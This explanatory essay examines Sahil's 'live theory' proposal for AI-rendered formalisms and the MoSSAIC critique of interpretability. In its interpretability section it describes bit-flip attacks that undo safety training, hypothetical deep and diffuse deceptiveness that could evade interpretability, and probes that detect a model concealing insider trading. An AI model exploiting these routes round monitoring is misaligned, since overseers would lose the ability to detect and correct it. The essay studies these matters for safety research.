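# Sahil's live theory and what it would change in alignment research

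## What live theory is and how it is meant to work

Live theory is a proposal by Sahil, an AI safety researcher, for how researchers should share theoretical ideas once AI is cheap, fast and part of every ordinary tool. At present, a theorist who wants others to use an insight turns it into a formalism, a fixed set of definitions and equations, and publishes that. Under live theory, the theorist would publish the insight itself in a partly informal state, and AI would turn it into a suitable formalism for each use. AI safety relies heavily on concepts like "deception" and "power", and Sahil doubts that any single formula can capture them.

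### Sahil and the project's names

Sahil publishes under a first name only, and more than one reader of the best-known explainer of these ideas asked in the comments who Sahil was. In *[AI Safety Workshop @ EA Hotel] Autostructures*, a funding request on the charity platform Manifund, Sahil listed degrees in engineering, mathematics, economics and computer science. Sahil also mentioned earlier time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for mathematical work on advanced AI, and at SERI MATS, which trains new researchers under mentors.

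The project has had four names, and they overlap. The first was High Actuation Spaces, which was part of the 2024 round of AI Safety Camp, a research programme for volunteers, according to Manifund's *Collaborating with Sahil K to develop a DAG formalism to express instrumentality*. Sahil's proposal, *High Actuation Spaces*, concerned settings where "actuation is extremely cheap and fast, but not free and instantaneous". Imagination is an easy example, because the brain rearranges itself almost at once when someone is asked to picture a zebra-striped laptop. Sahil expected more of the physical world to behave like this as AI spread. The proposal already listed "live theory" as its background method.

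Live Theory then became the title of a series of posts. Autostructures was the name of a workshop planned for November 2024 in Blackpool, and later of an AI Safety Camp project. In *Groundless Alignment Residency 2025*, Prasad dates the project to January to April 2025. A call for volunteers for the 2026 round, *Autostructures craftsmanship in the age of vibes*, names Kuil Schoneveld and Sahil as research leads, and a comment beneath it likens the project to an introductory course in live theory. Groundless is the community that has grown around this work. *Diffuse Concepts*, on the Groundless website, treats "diffuse concepts" and "live theory" as two names for one approach.

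Much of the case for live theory was written by people other than Sahil. Abram Demski, a researcher who has discussed these ideas with Sahil at length, wrote the explainer *What, if not agency?* (2025) and described it as somewhere between Demski's own thinking and Sahil's. Groundless' *Research* credits Matt Farr and colleagues with the paper on MoSSAIC (Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities), which applies the approach to AI safety.

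### The research fields it addresses

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people want, and to accept correction when they fail to. Agent foundations approaches this problem by seeking mathematical accounts of agents that hold regardless of what the agents are built from. According to *We are confused about agency*, most of its established agendas each address a particular confusion about agency that bears on safety. Prosaic alignment starts from current machine-learning systems and their likely successors. Mechanistic interpretability, usually considered part of prosaic alignment, tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by how its internal parts work.

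Sahil's *High Actuation Spaces* warns against learning only from existing systems, and equally against reasoning only about ideal agents at the limit of intelligence. Live theory aims to keep the detail of each case while still allowing insights from one case to be used in others.

### Two ways to generalize

Sahil introduces the subject with two questions. The first is whether there is an alternative to how mathematics seems to generalize, which is by creating a variable and later substituting a value for it. The second is what generalization is for.

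Exponential growth illustrates the ordinary procedure. A bank balance and a colony of bacteria can both grow in proportion to their size. Someone notices this common pattern, ignores the other details, and writes a formula with slots for the starting amount, the growth rate and the time. A banker or a biologist then fills in the slots. The formula works for both because it leaves out what differs between them. If the bacteria run out of food, the biologist has to notice and adjust the formula by hand.

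Sahil's circle acknowledges that this arrangement has served science extremely well. *The effectiveness of systematic thinking*, the first half of an introduction to Sahil's vision, argues that intellectual progress scaled poorly before the scientific revolution. The second half, *Scaling what used not to scale*, compares the products of systems to trousers in standard sizes, which fit everyone moderately well but nobody exactly.

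The standard illustration of the alternative is an email to conference guests. An organizer can write a template that begins "Dear {FirstName}" and let software fill in each name from a list. Or the organizer can write an email-prompt, which explains what the message should achieve, and give it to a language model with what they know about each guest. One guest gets a paragraph about wheelchair access and another gets a reminder of last year's argument over dinner. The emails need not have a sentence in common, though they all come from the same intention. Groundless uses the example to show how something can reach many people without a shared template. The Autostructures call describes it as "only an intuition pump" and cautions that such emails might not be good to have.

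In research, an expert writes a theory-prompt, which might hold intuitions, examples, warnings about misuse and some equations. A practitioner writes an application-prompt, which describes who is involved in a particular setting, what they can do and what the practitioner needs to know. AI combines the two into definitions and equations for that setting, a step called rendering. The practitioner uses the result, and the expert revises the theory-prompt in light of what happens. In Sahil's sketch of this loop, AI follows a monetary theorist's conversations and connects them to regulators elsewhere who are worried about inflation. It proposes measures, the regulators try them, and the outcome feeds into the theorist's next conversation.

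Sahil wants rendering to become so easy and dependable that people think of it much like setting x to 5 in an equation. Unlike a variable, which accepts only the kind of value the equation's author foresaw, an application-prompt can contain a fact that nobody planned for.

### The argument, claim by claim

Sahil has set out the reasoning as a list of claims and implications, and calls them "oversimplified". In paraphrase, with numbers added, they run:

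1. At present, scaling depends on copying a fixed structure, as when every visitor's browser runs the same website code.
2. For a short period AI will stay only mildly creative while its cost, delay and error rate fall, and people will adopt it widely.
3. Such AI can turn informal instructions, like prompts and comments, into formal ones, like code.
4. Scaling will therefore stop requiring one universal structure, because AI can make structure on the spot to suit local needs.
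5. General theories exist to make insights portable.
6. They now do this mainly through formalisms with parameters, such as equations.
7. A formalism with parameters is one more fixed structure that people copy.
8. AI will therefore let insights scale without anyone finding a common pattern.
9. The result will be a new kind of generalization, and a kind of substitution that handles more subtlety than formal operations can.

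Claims 4, 8 and 9 are the inferences. Claim 3 describes something programmers already do routinely, and claims 5 to 7 are a fair but incomplete account of how theories work. The argument depends most on the inference to claim 8.

A theory carries over to a new setting only if its core insight stays the same. With an equation, this is easy to see because both settings use the same formula, and a theorem proved about the formula holds in every setting that meets its assumptions. Once AI writes a new formalism for each setting, that guarantee is lost, and the transfer depends on how the AI interprets the theory-prompt. So the argument needs a premise that is not on the list, namely that an AI of only mild creativity can tell what is essential in an insight and preserve it while every symbol changes. Code is an encouraging precedent, but someone who asks for a website can look at the page and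 complain. It is much less clear whether anyone could check an AI-written theory of deception as easily.

Claim 2 has a different role. Demski remarks that Sahil's vision is in many places "both normative and predictive". It forecasts that AI will be cheap and only mildly creative for a while, and it relies on that forecast to recommend that experts spend their effort on theory-prompts. If AI turned out to be highly creative, item 8 would be easier to believe, but humans would have less reason to write the theory-prompt.

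### A worked example: power

In Sahil's own example, theorists from several disciplines who want to define power could write a prompt that conveys what they mean by it, instead of looking for one unifying equation. AI would then use the prompt to write a definition for each discipline. Sahil gives no figures, and the two renderings below are an added illustration.

Suppose the theory-prompt describes power as the difference an agent's wishes can make to what happens. The first application-prompt comes from a committee of three whose members hold 3, 2 and 1 votes and need 4 to pass a motion. A reasonable rendering is the normalized Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power based on counting the members of each winning coalition without whom that coalition would lose.

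Three coalitions win: 3 with 2, 3 with 1, and all three voters together. The voter with 3 votes is critical in all of them, the voter with 2 only in the first, and the voter with 1 only in the second. That makes five critical positions, so the index gives the largest voter 3/5 and the other two 1/5 each, even though one of them has twice as many votes as the other.

The second application-prompt concerns a single agent that picks one of k options. Each option's reward is drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the agent sees the rewards before it chooses. Here power might become the reward the agent can expect from its best option. The chance that all k rewards fall below some value x is x^k, so the expected best reward is k/(k+1), which is 0.5 with one option and 0.75 with three.

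These two definitions have little in common mathematically. The committee's index divides a fixed total, so one member's share can grow only if another's shrinks, while the lone agent can gain without anyone else losing. No choice of votes and quota turns the first formula into the second. What makes them both versions of the same idea?

Sharing the word "power" isn't enough to connect the two calculations, because electrical engineers also use it for something they measure in watts. A shared formula would be enough, and a determined theorist might find one, since both calculations average over what is unknown. The first gives equal weight to every combination of votes, and the second to every level of reward. But if someone built a general formula from that similarity, they would have generalized in the ordinary way, and the example would no longer need live theory.

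An approach in between looks more promising. The theory-prompt could include tests that any rendering must pass, for instance that an agent shouldn't lose power by gaining resources. If the middle voter gets one more vote and the quota stays at 4, that voter's share rises from 1/5 to 1/3. If the lone agent gets two more options, its expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Both renderings pass the test in these cases. But many bad definitions would also pass a single test, and a list of tests long enough to exclude them all starts to look like a set of axioms, which is itself a formalism.

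Sahil has not supplied a criterion for deciding whether a rendering has kept the point. Sahil writes that perhaps no single formal definition unifies the various senses of "sensitivity", another central term, though a usable "live definition" might. A talk abstract that Sahil has circulated compares the question to asking in what sense a textbook that adapts to each reader is still one book. The comparison makes the idea less strange, but it doesn't help a committee clerk judge a particular rendering.

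### Not autoformalization, and not an AI scientist

Autoformalization means using AI to translate mathematics that someone has already stated into a form a computer can check. Sahil expects people to mistake live theory for this and hopes to prevent it. In the committee example, autoformalization could translate "the index gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5" into a proof language so that a machine could confirm it. That check would not show whether the Banzhaf index was the right notion of power for that committee. Live theory is about the earlier step of choosing definitions. According to the Autostructures call, proofs work within a particular system, and the aim is to produce the informal seeds from which whole systems grow.

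Live theory is harder to distinguish from an autonomous AI scientist. Groundless explicitly rules out "AI Scientists", and *Scaling what used not to scale* proposes thinking of the AI as a translation service for every medium. The AI would mainly carry human insights from one context to another, doing the interpretive labour while people decide what matters.

Yet that labour includes theoretical decisions. The Shapley–Shubik index, an equally respectable measure of voting power, counts the orders in which voters might join a coalition. For the same committee it gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. An AI that renders "power" for the committee has to pick one of the two indices, and a careful practitioner would specify in the application-prompt whether the order of joining matters. If the practitioner doesn't know to mention it, the AI decides a theoretical question on its own. The AI is then doing more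 than translation, though it is still far from choosing its own research problems.

### The four gates

Sahil planned to defend all this in four stages, called "gates," that a reader would have to pass through. "Possible" would cover what live theory is and whether anyone can conceive of it working. "Bearable" would argue that theorizing has always been like this. "Desirable" would describe the opportunities it creates when researchers embrace it, and "Necessary," which appears only in the notes, would connect it to threats from AI. The division is sensible because a critic who thinks live theory is impossible needs a different reply from one who thinks it is undesirable.

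The next post was supposed to cover the first two gates, but it does not seem to have appeared. The titles visible on Sahil's author page in June 2026 include pieces on interface design, decentralized intelligence and what Sahil calls epistemic bureaucratization, but none on a gate. A reader of Demski's explainer had already complained that the newest post in the series was seven months old. Parts of the material appear in the list of claims above and in the MoSSAIC work, but the stage-by-stage defence that Sahil promised is still missing.

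## Formal theory, agent foundations and concepts that depend on context

Matt Farr and colleagues argue in the MoSSAIC papers that alignment researchers do not know how to deal with context. They blame the fixed formalisms through which researchers share ideas and offer live theory as a supplement.

### Too much context and too little

According to Farr and colleagues, prosaic alignment keeps too much context and agent foundations keeps too little. A researcher who studies one network takes its substrate (the architecture and everything beneath it) for granted, so the findings may fail once a developer changes that layer. The theorems of agent foundations cover every possible agent because they leave out the details that determine how a real system behaves, and skilled people have to put those details back by trial and error, one case at a time. Farr and colleagues think this dilemma comes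 from the tools of theory rather than from AI itself.

They admit that their argument against agent foundations is less developed than their argument against prosaic work. They also exempt two research programmes from the dilemma. Singular learning theory uses geometry to study how networks learn, and the causal incentives agenda uses causal diagrams to work out what an agent has reason to influence. Both programmes rely on ordinary mathematics, so if they do avoid the two extremes, using fixed formalisms doesn't force researchers into either one.

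Sahil also complains more specifically that the simplifications in theories of superintelligence at its limit "don't decay gracefully" when someone applies them to anything less extreme. The prisoner's dilemma in game theory is a good example. Each player gains by betraying the other, though both would do better if neither did. If two perfectly rational players repeat the game a known number of times, standard theory predicts betrayal in every round. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson proved in 1982 that this changes if one player sees even a small chance that the other will start by cooperating and then copy the first player's previous move. The number of rounds with a betrayal then stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. A tiny departure from the ideal can therefore change behaviour completely, which fits Sahil's complaint, although economists discovered this by doing more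 game theory.

### What Sahil would keep of formal work

In live theory, AI would still produce equations, definitions and models, and a proof within one of these models would be as valid as any other proof. But people might discard each formalism after one use and keep only the theory-prompt. Sahil values clarity, precision and interoperability, and treats formal systems as one way of achieving them.

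The model for this is what Terence Tao calls the "post-rigorous" stage of mathematical skill, in which an experienced mathematician thinks mostly in intuitions and converts them into a rigorous argument when necessary. According to *Scaling what used not to scale*, these intuitions now spread mainly from supervisors to doctoral students, and live theory would distribute them as widely as proofs. Systematic thinking would still be important, according to the same essay, because people need systems to build complex thoughts.

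Others in the project go further. Groundless predicts that formal verification and mathematical invariants "will not keep pace" with AI systems that adapt their deception. Sahil has speculated that, far enough in the future, reliable informal methods might replace systematization entirely. Researchers can try theory-prompts now without accepting that forecast.

### Deception, harm and power as family resemblances

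Farr describes concepts such as "deception", "harm" and "power" as family resemblances, a term from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose example was games. Football is like chess in having a winner and like a child's game of bouncing a ball against a wall in using a ball, but it is hard to find one feature that every game has and nothing else does. People recognize a new game by its likeness to others they know.

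Deception can look similar. A definition based on intention excludes a harmless fly whose wasp-like stripes mislead birds, because the fly doesn't intend anything. One based on false statements excludes a salesman who misleads a customer by saying only true things. One based on false beliefs excludes a lie that nobody believes.

Groundless concludes that no one can define a single formalism for deception. That is too strong, because Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues published one in 2023. Their paper, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, defines deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. This excludes the fly and the failed lie, which may be sensible for someone designing an AI system. A more defensible claim is that no single definition suits every purpose, since a biologist has good reason to include the fly.

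A long failure to agree on a definition doesn't show that none exists. Before the 1930s, calculability was an informal idea, meaning roughly that someone could carry out a calculation by following rules, and an observer in 1930 could reasonably have called it a family resemblance concept. Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing then worked with definitions that looked nothing alike, and mathematicians proved that all of them pick out the same functions.

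### The sorting example

The MoSSAIC papers compare two methods of sorting a list to show what general theory leaves out. Quicksort and mergesort both take on the order of n log n steps, on average, to sort n items. But the step count doesn't include the effect of memory speed, and a processor can read data from its cache, a small fast memory, about 300 times faster than from main memory.

Suppose a read from the cache takes 1 unit of time and a miss, which sends the processor to main memory, takes 300. A program that misses 10% of the time averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 300 = 30.9 units per read. One that misses 1% of the time averages 0.99 + 3 = 3.99. With the same number of reads, the first program spends nearly eight times as long reading.

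The arithmetic supports the general point, but the papers' explanation of why mergesort performs poorly is doubtful. They say that merging makes the processor jump between scattered memory locations, but merging reads two sorted runs from start to finish and writes a third in order. *The Influence of Caches on the Performance of Sorting* (Anthony LaMarca and Richard Ladner, 1997) attributes the problem to the way a simple mergesort goes through the entire list on every pass. If the list is large, each pass pushes data out of the cache before the next pass needs it. Quicksort keeps splitting the list until each piece fits in the cache, then finishes sorting that piece there. LaMarca and Ladner made mergesort faster by having it work in cache-sized pieces too. Radix sort would have been a better example, because they found that it executes very few instructions but missed the cache so often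 that it was slower than the efficient comparison-based methods.

Formal theory has already incorporated this kind of context for caches. In 1988 Alok Aggarwal and Jeffrey Vitter published a model with two extra parameters, the number of items M that fit in fast memory and the number B that move together in a block. Sorting N items then takes on the order of (N/B) × log(N/B) block transfers, where the logarithm has base M/B. For example, if a cache holds about a million items, sorting about a billion items one cacheful at a time leaves 1,024 sorted runs. Merging the runs in pairs takes ten passes, while merging them all at once takes one, provided that the cache has room for a block from each run. In 1999 Matteo Frigo and colleagues showed that, under a mild assumption about the cache, an algorithm can match the formula's bound without taking M or B as inputs.

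The example shows that a theory can omit something important and that people needed years of skilled work to put it back, but it doesn't show that the missing context is impossible to formalize. Live theory might still make that work easier, particularly for graphics processors, where tuning programs to the hardware has become its own specialism.

### The inflation example

In the second example, from economics, Guido Lorenzoni and Iván Werning argue in *Inflation is Conflict* (2023) that the immediate cause of inflation is disagreement about relative prices. In a much simplified version, workers set wages so that a week's pay buys 105 baskets of goods, and firms then set prices so that it buys 100. Each side undoes the other's move, and prices rise by 5% every round. The economists work out this one insight in several models and describe it as a framework that "sits on top of most models".

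Farr and colleagues see this as an insight that no single formalism contains, and they expect "deception" and "power-seeking" to need the same treatment. It is a better example than sorting because the models really differ. But Lorenzoni and Werning applied the insight across the models without help from AI, and other economists can check each model line by line. The example shows that experts can apply an insight across different models, but leaves open whether a moderately creative AI could.

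Lorenzoni and Werning also compare their framework to growth accounting, which splits a country's growth into the contributions of capital and labour and a remainder. Growth accounting isn't tied to a particular model of growth, but it is still an equation, so an idea can apply across many models and have an exact form.

### The case for exact definitions

Researchers in agent foundations want exact definitions partly because two people who share a definition can settle a disagreement with a proof or a counterexample. A proof also covers cases that nobody has tested, which matters if the first failure of a powerful AI system could be catastrophic.

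Another argument concerns the order in which skills develop. *mathematical superintelligence* recounts a doctoral examination in which an examiner asked whether teaching formal mathematics to AI was futile, given that human mathematics ends up post-rigorous. The candidate got the examiners to agree that current AI was still between the pre-rigorous and rigorous stages, and concluded that formal mathematics is "the necessary path" to the post-rigorous stage. AI has improved a great deal at mathematics since then. Even so, Tao's post-rigorous mathematician can always go back to a rigorous argument, while a theory-prompt by itself doesn't give its users one.

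The alignment researcher John Wentworth holds a view that conflicts more directly with live theory. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he proposes that the structure of the physical world makes certain summaries useful, so a wide variety of minds will converge on roughly the same concepts. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas matter at a distance, but hardly anything about its individual molecules does, so any mind that has to predict how gases behave will find temperature and pressure useful.

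Wentworth and David Lorell later worked out conditions under which two minds must share a concept. Imagine some data in two parts, and two observers who each summarize it. A summary counts as natural if it meets two conditions:

1. Either part of the data is enough to work the summary out.
2. Once someone knows the summary, neither part says anything further about the other.

Suppose Ann's summary meets condition 1 and Ben's meets condition 2. Each part of the data then determines Ann's summary, so computing it from either part gives the same result. Given Ben's summary, the two parts are independent, so the two results are too. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Ben's summary determines Ann's. If both summaries meet both conditions, each determines the other, and Ann and Ben have the same concept under different names. The bias of a coin comes close to meeting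 both conditions when the data are two long runs of tosses.

This makes the dispute about family resemblance more precise. If "deception" is natural in this sense, someone who had seen only half the varieties of deception could work out the concept that also fits the other half. If studying poker bluffs leads to a different concept than studying striped flies, condition 1 fails, as Farr would predict. Nobody has settled this for the concepts that matter most to AI safety, and the answer may well differ between "deception" and "power".

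Sahil objects to searching for "cores", "invariants" and "convergences", arguing that they capture only what phenomena have in common. One target is the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that language models have "quasi-beliefs", states that resemble beliefs closely enough for the word to be useful. Sahil would rather create a separate label for each context and track which of the usual implications of "belief" hold there. This is a good way to avoid false analogies. But people want general theories largely so that they can predict what will happen in new contexts, and they can't do that with a collection of labels that doesn't cover those contexts yet.

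### Does AI formalization keep the meaning?

Many people can find a mistake in a published equation that everyone uses. A formalism produced for one practitioner may never have another reader, so any check that it keeps the expert's meaning has to happen when it is produced.

Autoformalization is an easier task than rendering, because the original statement is already fairly exact, and researchers have measured how well AI does it. Most of them use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean can confirm that a statement is well formed and that a proof of it is correct, but not that the statement is the one somebody wanted. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions to an AI system that call this mismatch the "#1 failure mode" of the field and tell the system to leave a gap in a proof rather than change the claim.

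*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested AI systems on 227 statements from university textbooks. An output passed if Lean accepted it and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for meaning. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed. Three people reviewed all 67 outputs that Lean accepted but the judges rejected, and a majority confirmed 54 of them as real errors.

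One of those errors came from translating a textbook statement that a non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The AI's version looks like a word-for-word translation but is false, because Lean's mathematical library assigns the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix that has none. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but lacks the identity. The three reviewers gave this output 10, 5 and 2.

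Access to Lean's error messages raised the agent's rate of valid output by 49.3 percentage points on average, but 22.1 of those points came from statements that did not have the intended meaning. An agent that keeps revising its work until a checker accepts it will sometimes lose the intended meaning, and a live-theory tool could easily do the same.

Working without tools, the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of the statements accepted when GPT-5.2 was the only judge, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2's own unaided attempts. AI models then reviewed their 54 rejections and attributed only 4 to translation errors and most of the rest to the judge. The two models' overall error rate is unknown because nobody reviewed the outputs that the judge accepted. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

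As translators improve, a larger share of the judge's rejections will be wrong unless the judge improves too. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of translations are bad, 79% of its rejections are correct. If 1% are bad, only 8% of its rejections are correct. Judges also vary in quality. LeanScorer, an automatic grader published by Yu and colleagues in 2025, agreed with the human majority in 45 of 59 cases, while the two-judge test of Zhang and colleagues agreed in 54 of the same 59.

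A correct formal proof doesn't show that the informal argument behind it is correct, either. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a proof that factored the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 incorrectly and asked for it in Lean. The chatbot returned a correct proof with the right factors. They found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version uses five. The theorem stands because Lean checked a complete proof of it, but people still need to check the written argument. The chatbot's silent repair is more worrying for live theory, because an expert whose insight is wrong might receive a working formalism and never discover the error.

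Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. This result concerns the worst case, so it rules out a perfect method but not a very good one.

### Can two renderings be compared or refuted?

A promising way to compare formal statements is to check what follows from them. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) generates test statements from the original text, some that should follow from a correct formalization and some that should not. It also checks what implies the formalization, because a claim that is too strong passes any test of its consequences alone. On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs, this method caught 89.6% of the formalizations whose meaning had drifted and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. An AI judge caught 63.3% of the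 drifted formalizations, and checking only that the statement was well formed caught 41.2%.

This works because the statements share a language, so Lean can try to derive one from another. The renderings of "power" for a voting committee and for a lone agent do not share one, so no theorem about votes implies or contradicts a theorem about expected rewards until someone defines both in common terms. Two renderings for the same setting are easier to compare. If a committee member has no power under one and some power under the other, at least one of them is wrong for that committee's purpose, and the committee's members can argue about which.

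Refuting a theory-prompt is harder still. When a prediction from a published equation fails, either the equation is wrong or someone misapplied it, but when a rendering fails, the expert can also blame the AI for missing the point. If that explanation is always available, no failed prediction can refute the theory-prompt. Having several AI models render the same prompts independently, before anyone knows the outcome, would partly solve this. If their predictions agree and turn out false, the theory-prompt is likely at fault. If they disagree, the prompt was too vague to predict anything. Sahil has acknowledged that the new kinds of proof and correspondence that live theory needs are "still under conceptual investigation".

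### Is misalignment a lack of sensitivity?

Sahil treats the alignment problem itself as open to this kind of rethinking. *The Logistics of Distribution of Meaning* describes many AI dangers as failures of sensitivity. It describes unfairness, for instance, as insensitivity to differences, and death as an extreme insensitivity to someone's being alive. A commenter objected that a misaligned superintelligence could be extremely sensitive to context and use what it noticed for its own goals. On that view, the problem is a difference in goals.

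Sahil replied that being sensitive to something means that its "meaningfulness" prompts "responsive caring action". Someone moved only by their own goals is therefore insensitive to yours. Sahil agreed that responsiveness to context alone can make things worse, and said that a personalized torture chamber would probably be worse than a standard one.

The reply is consistent, but it settles the dispute by definition. If sensitivity includes caring, any system with hostile goals lacks sensitivity, so "lack of sensitivity" and "different goals" describe the same failure. The definition doesn't explain how to make a system care. The commenter pressed this point, observing that a person can understand exactly what you mean by "good" and do the opposite. They suggested a separate word, such as "adaptability", for responsiveness without care.

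Sahil said that getting AI to internalize human values is very much the point of live theory. But rendering fits concepts to contexts, and a con artist who reads people well can do that too. Sahil concedes that feeding more local information to existing systems doesn't produce caring, and leaves the method for producing it to later work. Demski's explainer similarly describes all AI risks as risks of indifference, and one reader objected that this leaves out incompetence. Sensitivity leaves it out too, since a medical AI could put the patient first in every decision and still get the dose wrong.

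Sahil doesn't want to settle the terms of the problem yet, because future tools might supply better concepts. Sahil accepts that this limits how much anyone can build on the present ones. *Scaling what used not to scale* goes further, saying that people will have to renegotiate the meaning of "alignment" as quickly as the technology changes. The commenter argued more modestly that researchers developed AI safety when few of them expected language models to arrive before superintelligence, so they gave too little thought to how such models could fill in or adapt informal definitions. That is a good reason to add a method, but a weaker reason to reopen the whole problem.

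Constantly renegotiating the definition of alignment as the technology changes also makes progress harder to judge. A better score may mean only that the definition became easier to meet, and a company whose system fails the current definition has a motive to propose another. Developers could reduce these problems by testing each new system against the old definition as well as the new one.

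## Interpretability and evaluation when findings depend on context

Farr and colleagues aim most of their criticism at mechanistic interpretability, which they consider the clearest case of research that keeps too much context. If they are right, a researcher could correctly identify the part of a network responsible for a dangerous behaviour and still know little about the next system. In Manifund's *retroactive funding for developing new substrate flexible risk threat model*, Farr reports leading both versions of the MoSSAIC paper, with considerable mentorship and writing help from Sahil.

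### From weights to hardware

A network's weights are numbers that do nothing until something multiplies by them, and the architecture determines what each weight multiplies. The architecture runs as software, which relies on an operating system and libraries such as Nvidia's CUDA, and runs on physical chips. Each of these layers usually changes more slowly than the one above it. Interpretability researchers typically study the weights and the activations, which are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. They can ignore the lower layers as long as those stay the same.

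In 2026 the MoSSAIC team published a series of posts with examples of lower layers that affect safety. One is the numerical format of the weights, which developers often compress from 16 bits to 8 or 4 to save memory. Zahran and colleagues (2025) tested four formats against an attack that undoes a model's safety training by flipping individual bits in memory. With up to 25 flips, the attack succeeded less than 20% of the time against an 8-bit floating-point format. The 16-bit floating-point and 4-bit integer formats were much easier to break.

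The type of chip can matter too. Lin and colleagues (2025) flipped eight bits in the memory of one Nvidia graphics card but none on two others using the same methods. Nobody could tell from a model's ordinary answers which card it was running on.

### The two bets

Farr and colleagues argue that mechanistic interpretability rests on two unstated assumptions. The first is that the structure of networks will stay stable enough, as AI improves, for today's techniques to keep working. The second is that this structure will remain a reliable guide to what the systems do. The second assumption could prove false even if nobody invents a new architecture.

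Their evidence against the second bet includes self-repair. Researchers often test what a component does by removing it and measuring how the output changes. When McGrath and colleagues (2023) did this to layers of Chinchilla, a 7-billion-parameter language model, later layers typically restored about 70% of the original output.

Part of the self-repair effect comes from a step that rescales the activations to a standard size. Suppose a network's components add up to 8 units of support for the right answer, plus 6 units of unrelated activity at right angles to it. The total has length 10, so the rescaled support is 0.8. If someone removes a component that supplied 2 of the 8 units, the support drops to 6, and dividing by the original length of 10 would give 0.6. But the total length also drops, to about 8.5, so the rescaled support is 0.71. The rescaling has recovered about half of the loss,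 although no other component's output changed. Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed about 30% of self-repair in a small model, Pythia-160M, to this step, measured on the words where the removed component mattered most.

Anyone who judged the component by the final drop in performance would underestimate its importance. But Rushing and Nanda discovered this by removing parts of a network, so self-repair is mainly a reason to do such experiments more carefully, and weaker evidence that they can't work.

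### How a correct finding could stop applying

The mildest scenario in the MoSSAIC papers is a change in the tools around a model. Suppose researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, and it detects the model's goals well. A developer then puts the model inside an agent that keeps its plans in a text file. The probe works as well as before, but part of the plan is now outside the network. Agents with memory and tools are already ordinary products, so this scenario doesn't depend on future technology.

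A new architecture would be more disruptive. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models, reads text by updating a running state and has no explicit attention mechanism (the part of a transformer that relates words to each other). Ali and colleagues showed in 2024 that Mamba's computation is mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of attention, but they still had to alter the transformer tools before using them on it. Farr and colleagues count the alterations as a drawback. However, the tools did transfer, and an ordinary mathematical equivalence made this possible.

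If AI designs the architecture, people may not know what to look for. Farr and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip to tell two audio tones apart. The resulting circuit needed some parts that were not connected to the path from input to output, because it relied on electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring parts, which a wiring diagram would not have shown.

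The most extreme scenario is a system that keeps changing its own architecture or tools, perhaps faster than anyone can study it. Farr and colleagues see a very basic version of this in language models that learn a task from examples in their prompt. This example stretches the idea, because such learning changes none of the model's weights and researchers can study it in a fixed network.

Two further scenarios concern deception. "Deep deceptiveness" is Nate Soares's term for deception that arises from generally useful abilities, such as restating a problem in other terms. A researcher might find the internal process behind one kind of deceptive statement, but a flexible system could reach the same result through other steps that each look innocent. In "diffuse" deceptiveness, several AI systems each carry out some of the steps, so an accurate study of each system could miss what they do together.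 Both scenarios are hypothetical, and they would also limit live theory if its AI-written formalisms described only one network at a time.

### Do findings carry over between models?

Recent experiments give the first bet mixed support. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Alan Chen and colleagues ran language models of different sizes on the same text and fitted a map y ≈ Ax + b from one model's activations x to another's activations y. A probe that scores y as w·y then becomes a probe on x with score (Aᵀw)·x + w·b. Probes moved this way kept most of their performance.

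Chen and colleagues also transferred sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that re-express a model's activations as a few active features from a long list. Training an autoencoder for a larger model took up to 50% less compute when it started from one trained on a small model. Farr and colleagues say that moving insights between substrates takes intelligent, case-by-case work. Here a single formula was enough for the transfer, though the models were closely related.

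In work presented in 2025, Junxuan Wang and colleagues compared two architectures, transformers and Mamba, and found that they learn mostly similar features. Both also have a circuit for continuing a repeated pattern, but Mamba stores the information about each word one position later than a transformer does, so someone who applied the transformer explanation to Mamba unchanged would look in the wrong place.

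Evidence that models share a structure can also be loose. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that a structure found in Google's Gemma also appears in Microsoft's Phi, but only a broad family of related patterns carried over. Even within Gemma, the paper left open whether one compact patch was enough to produce the effect.

Other results suggest that some instability comes from the researchers' instruments. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting point. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, but only 30% were shared. The network was the same each time, so a feature's failure to reappear in a new model may be weak evidence about that model.

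Probes have transferred better between situations within one model. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive text, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. The chance that the best probe scored a random deceptive response above a random honest one was between 96% and 99.9%, depending on the test. All the tests used one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the paper considers the probes too weak to be a robust defence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* also points out that probes detect correlations, so a probe can work without revealing a cause.

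Together, the experiments are evidence against a strong reading of MoSSAIC, in which every change of substrate invalidates a finding. But they don't test an architecture designed by AI or a system that rewrites itself, the cases that worry Farr most.

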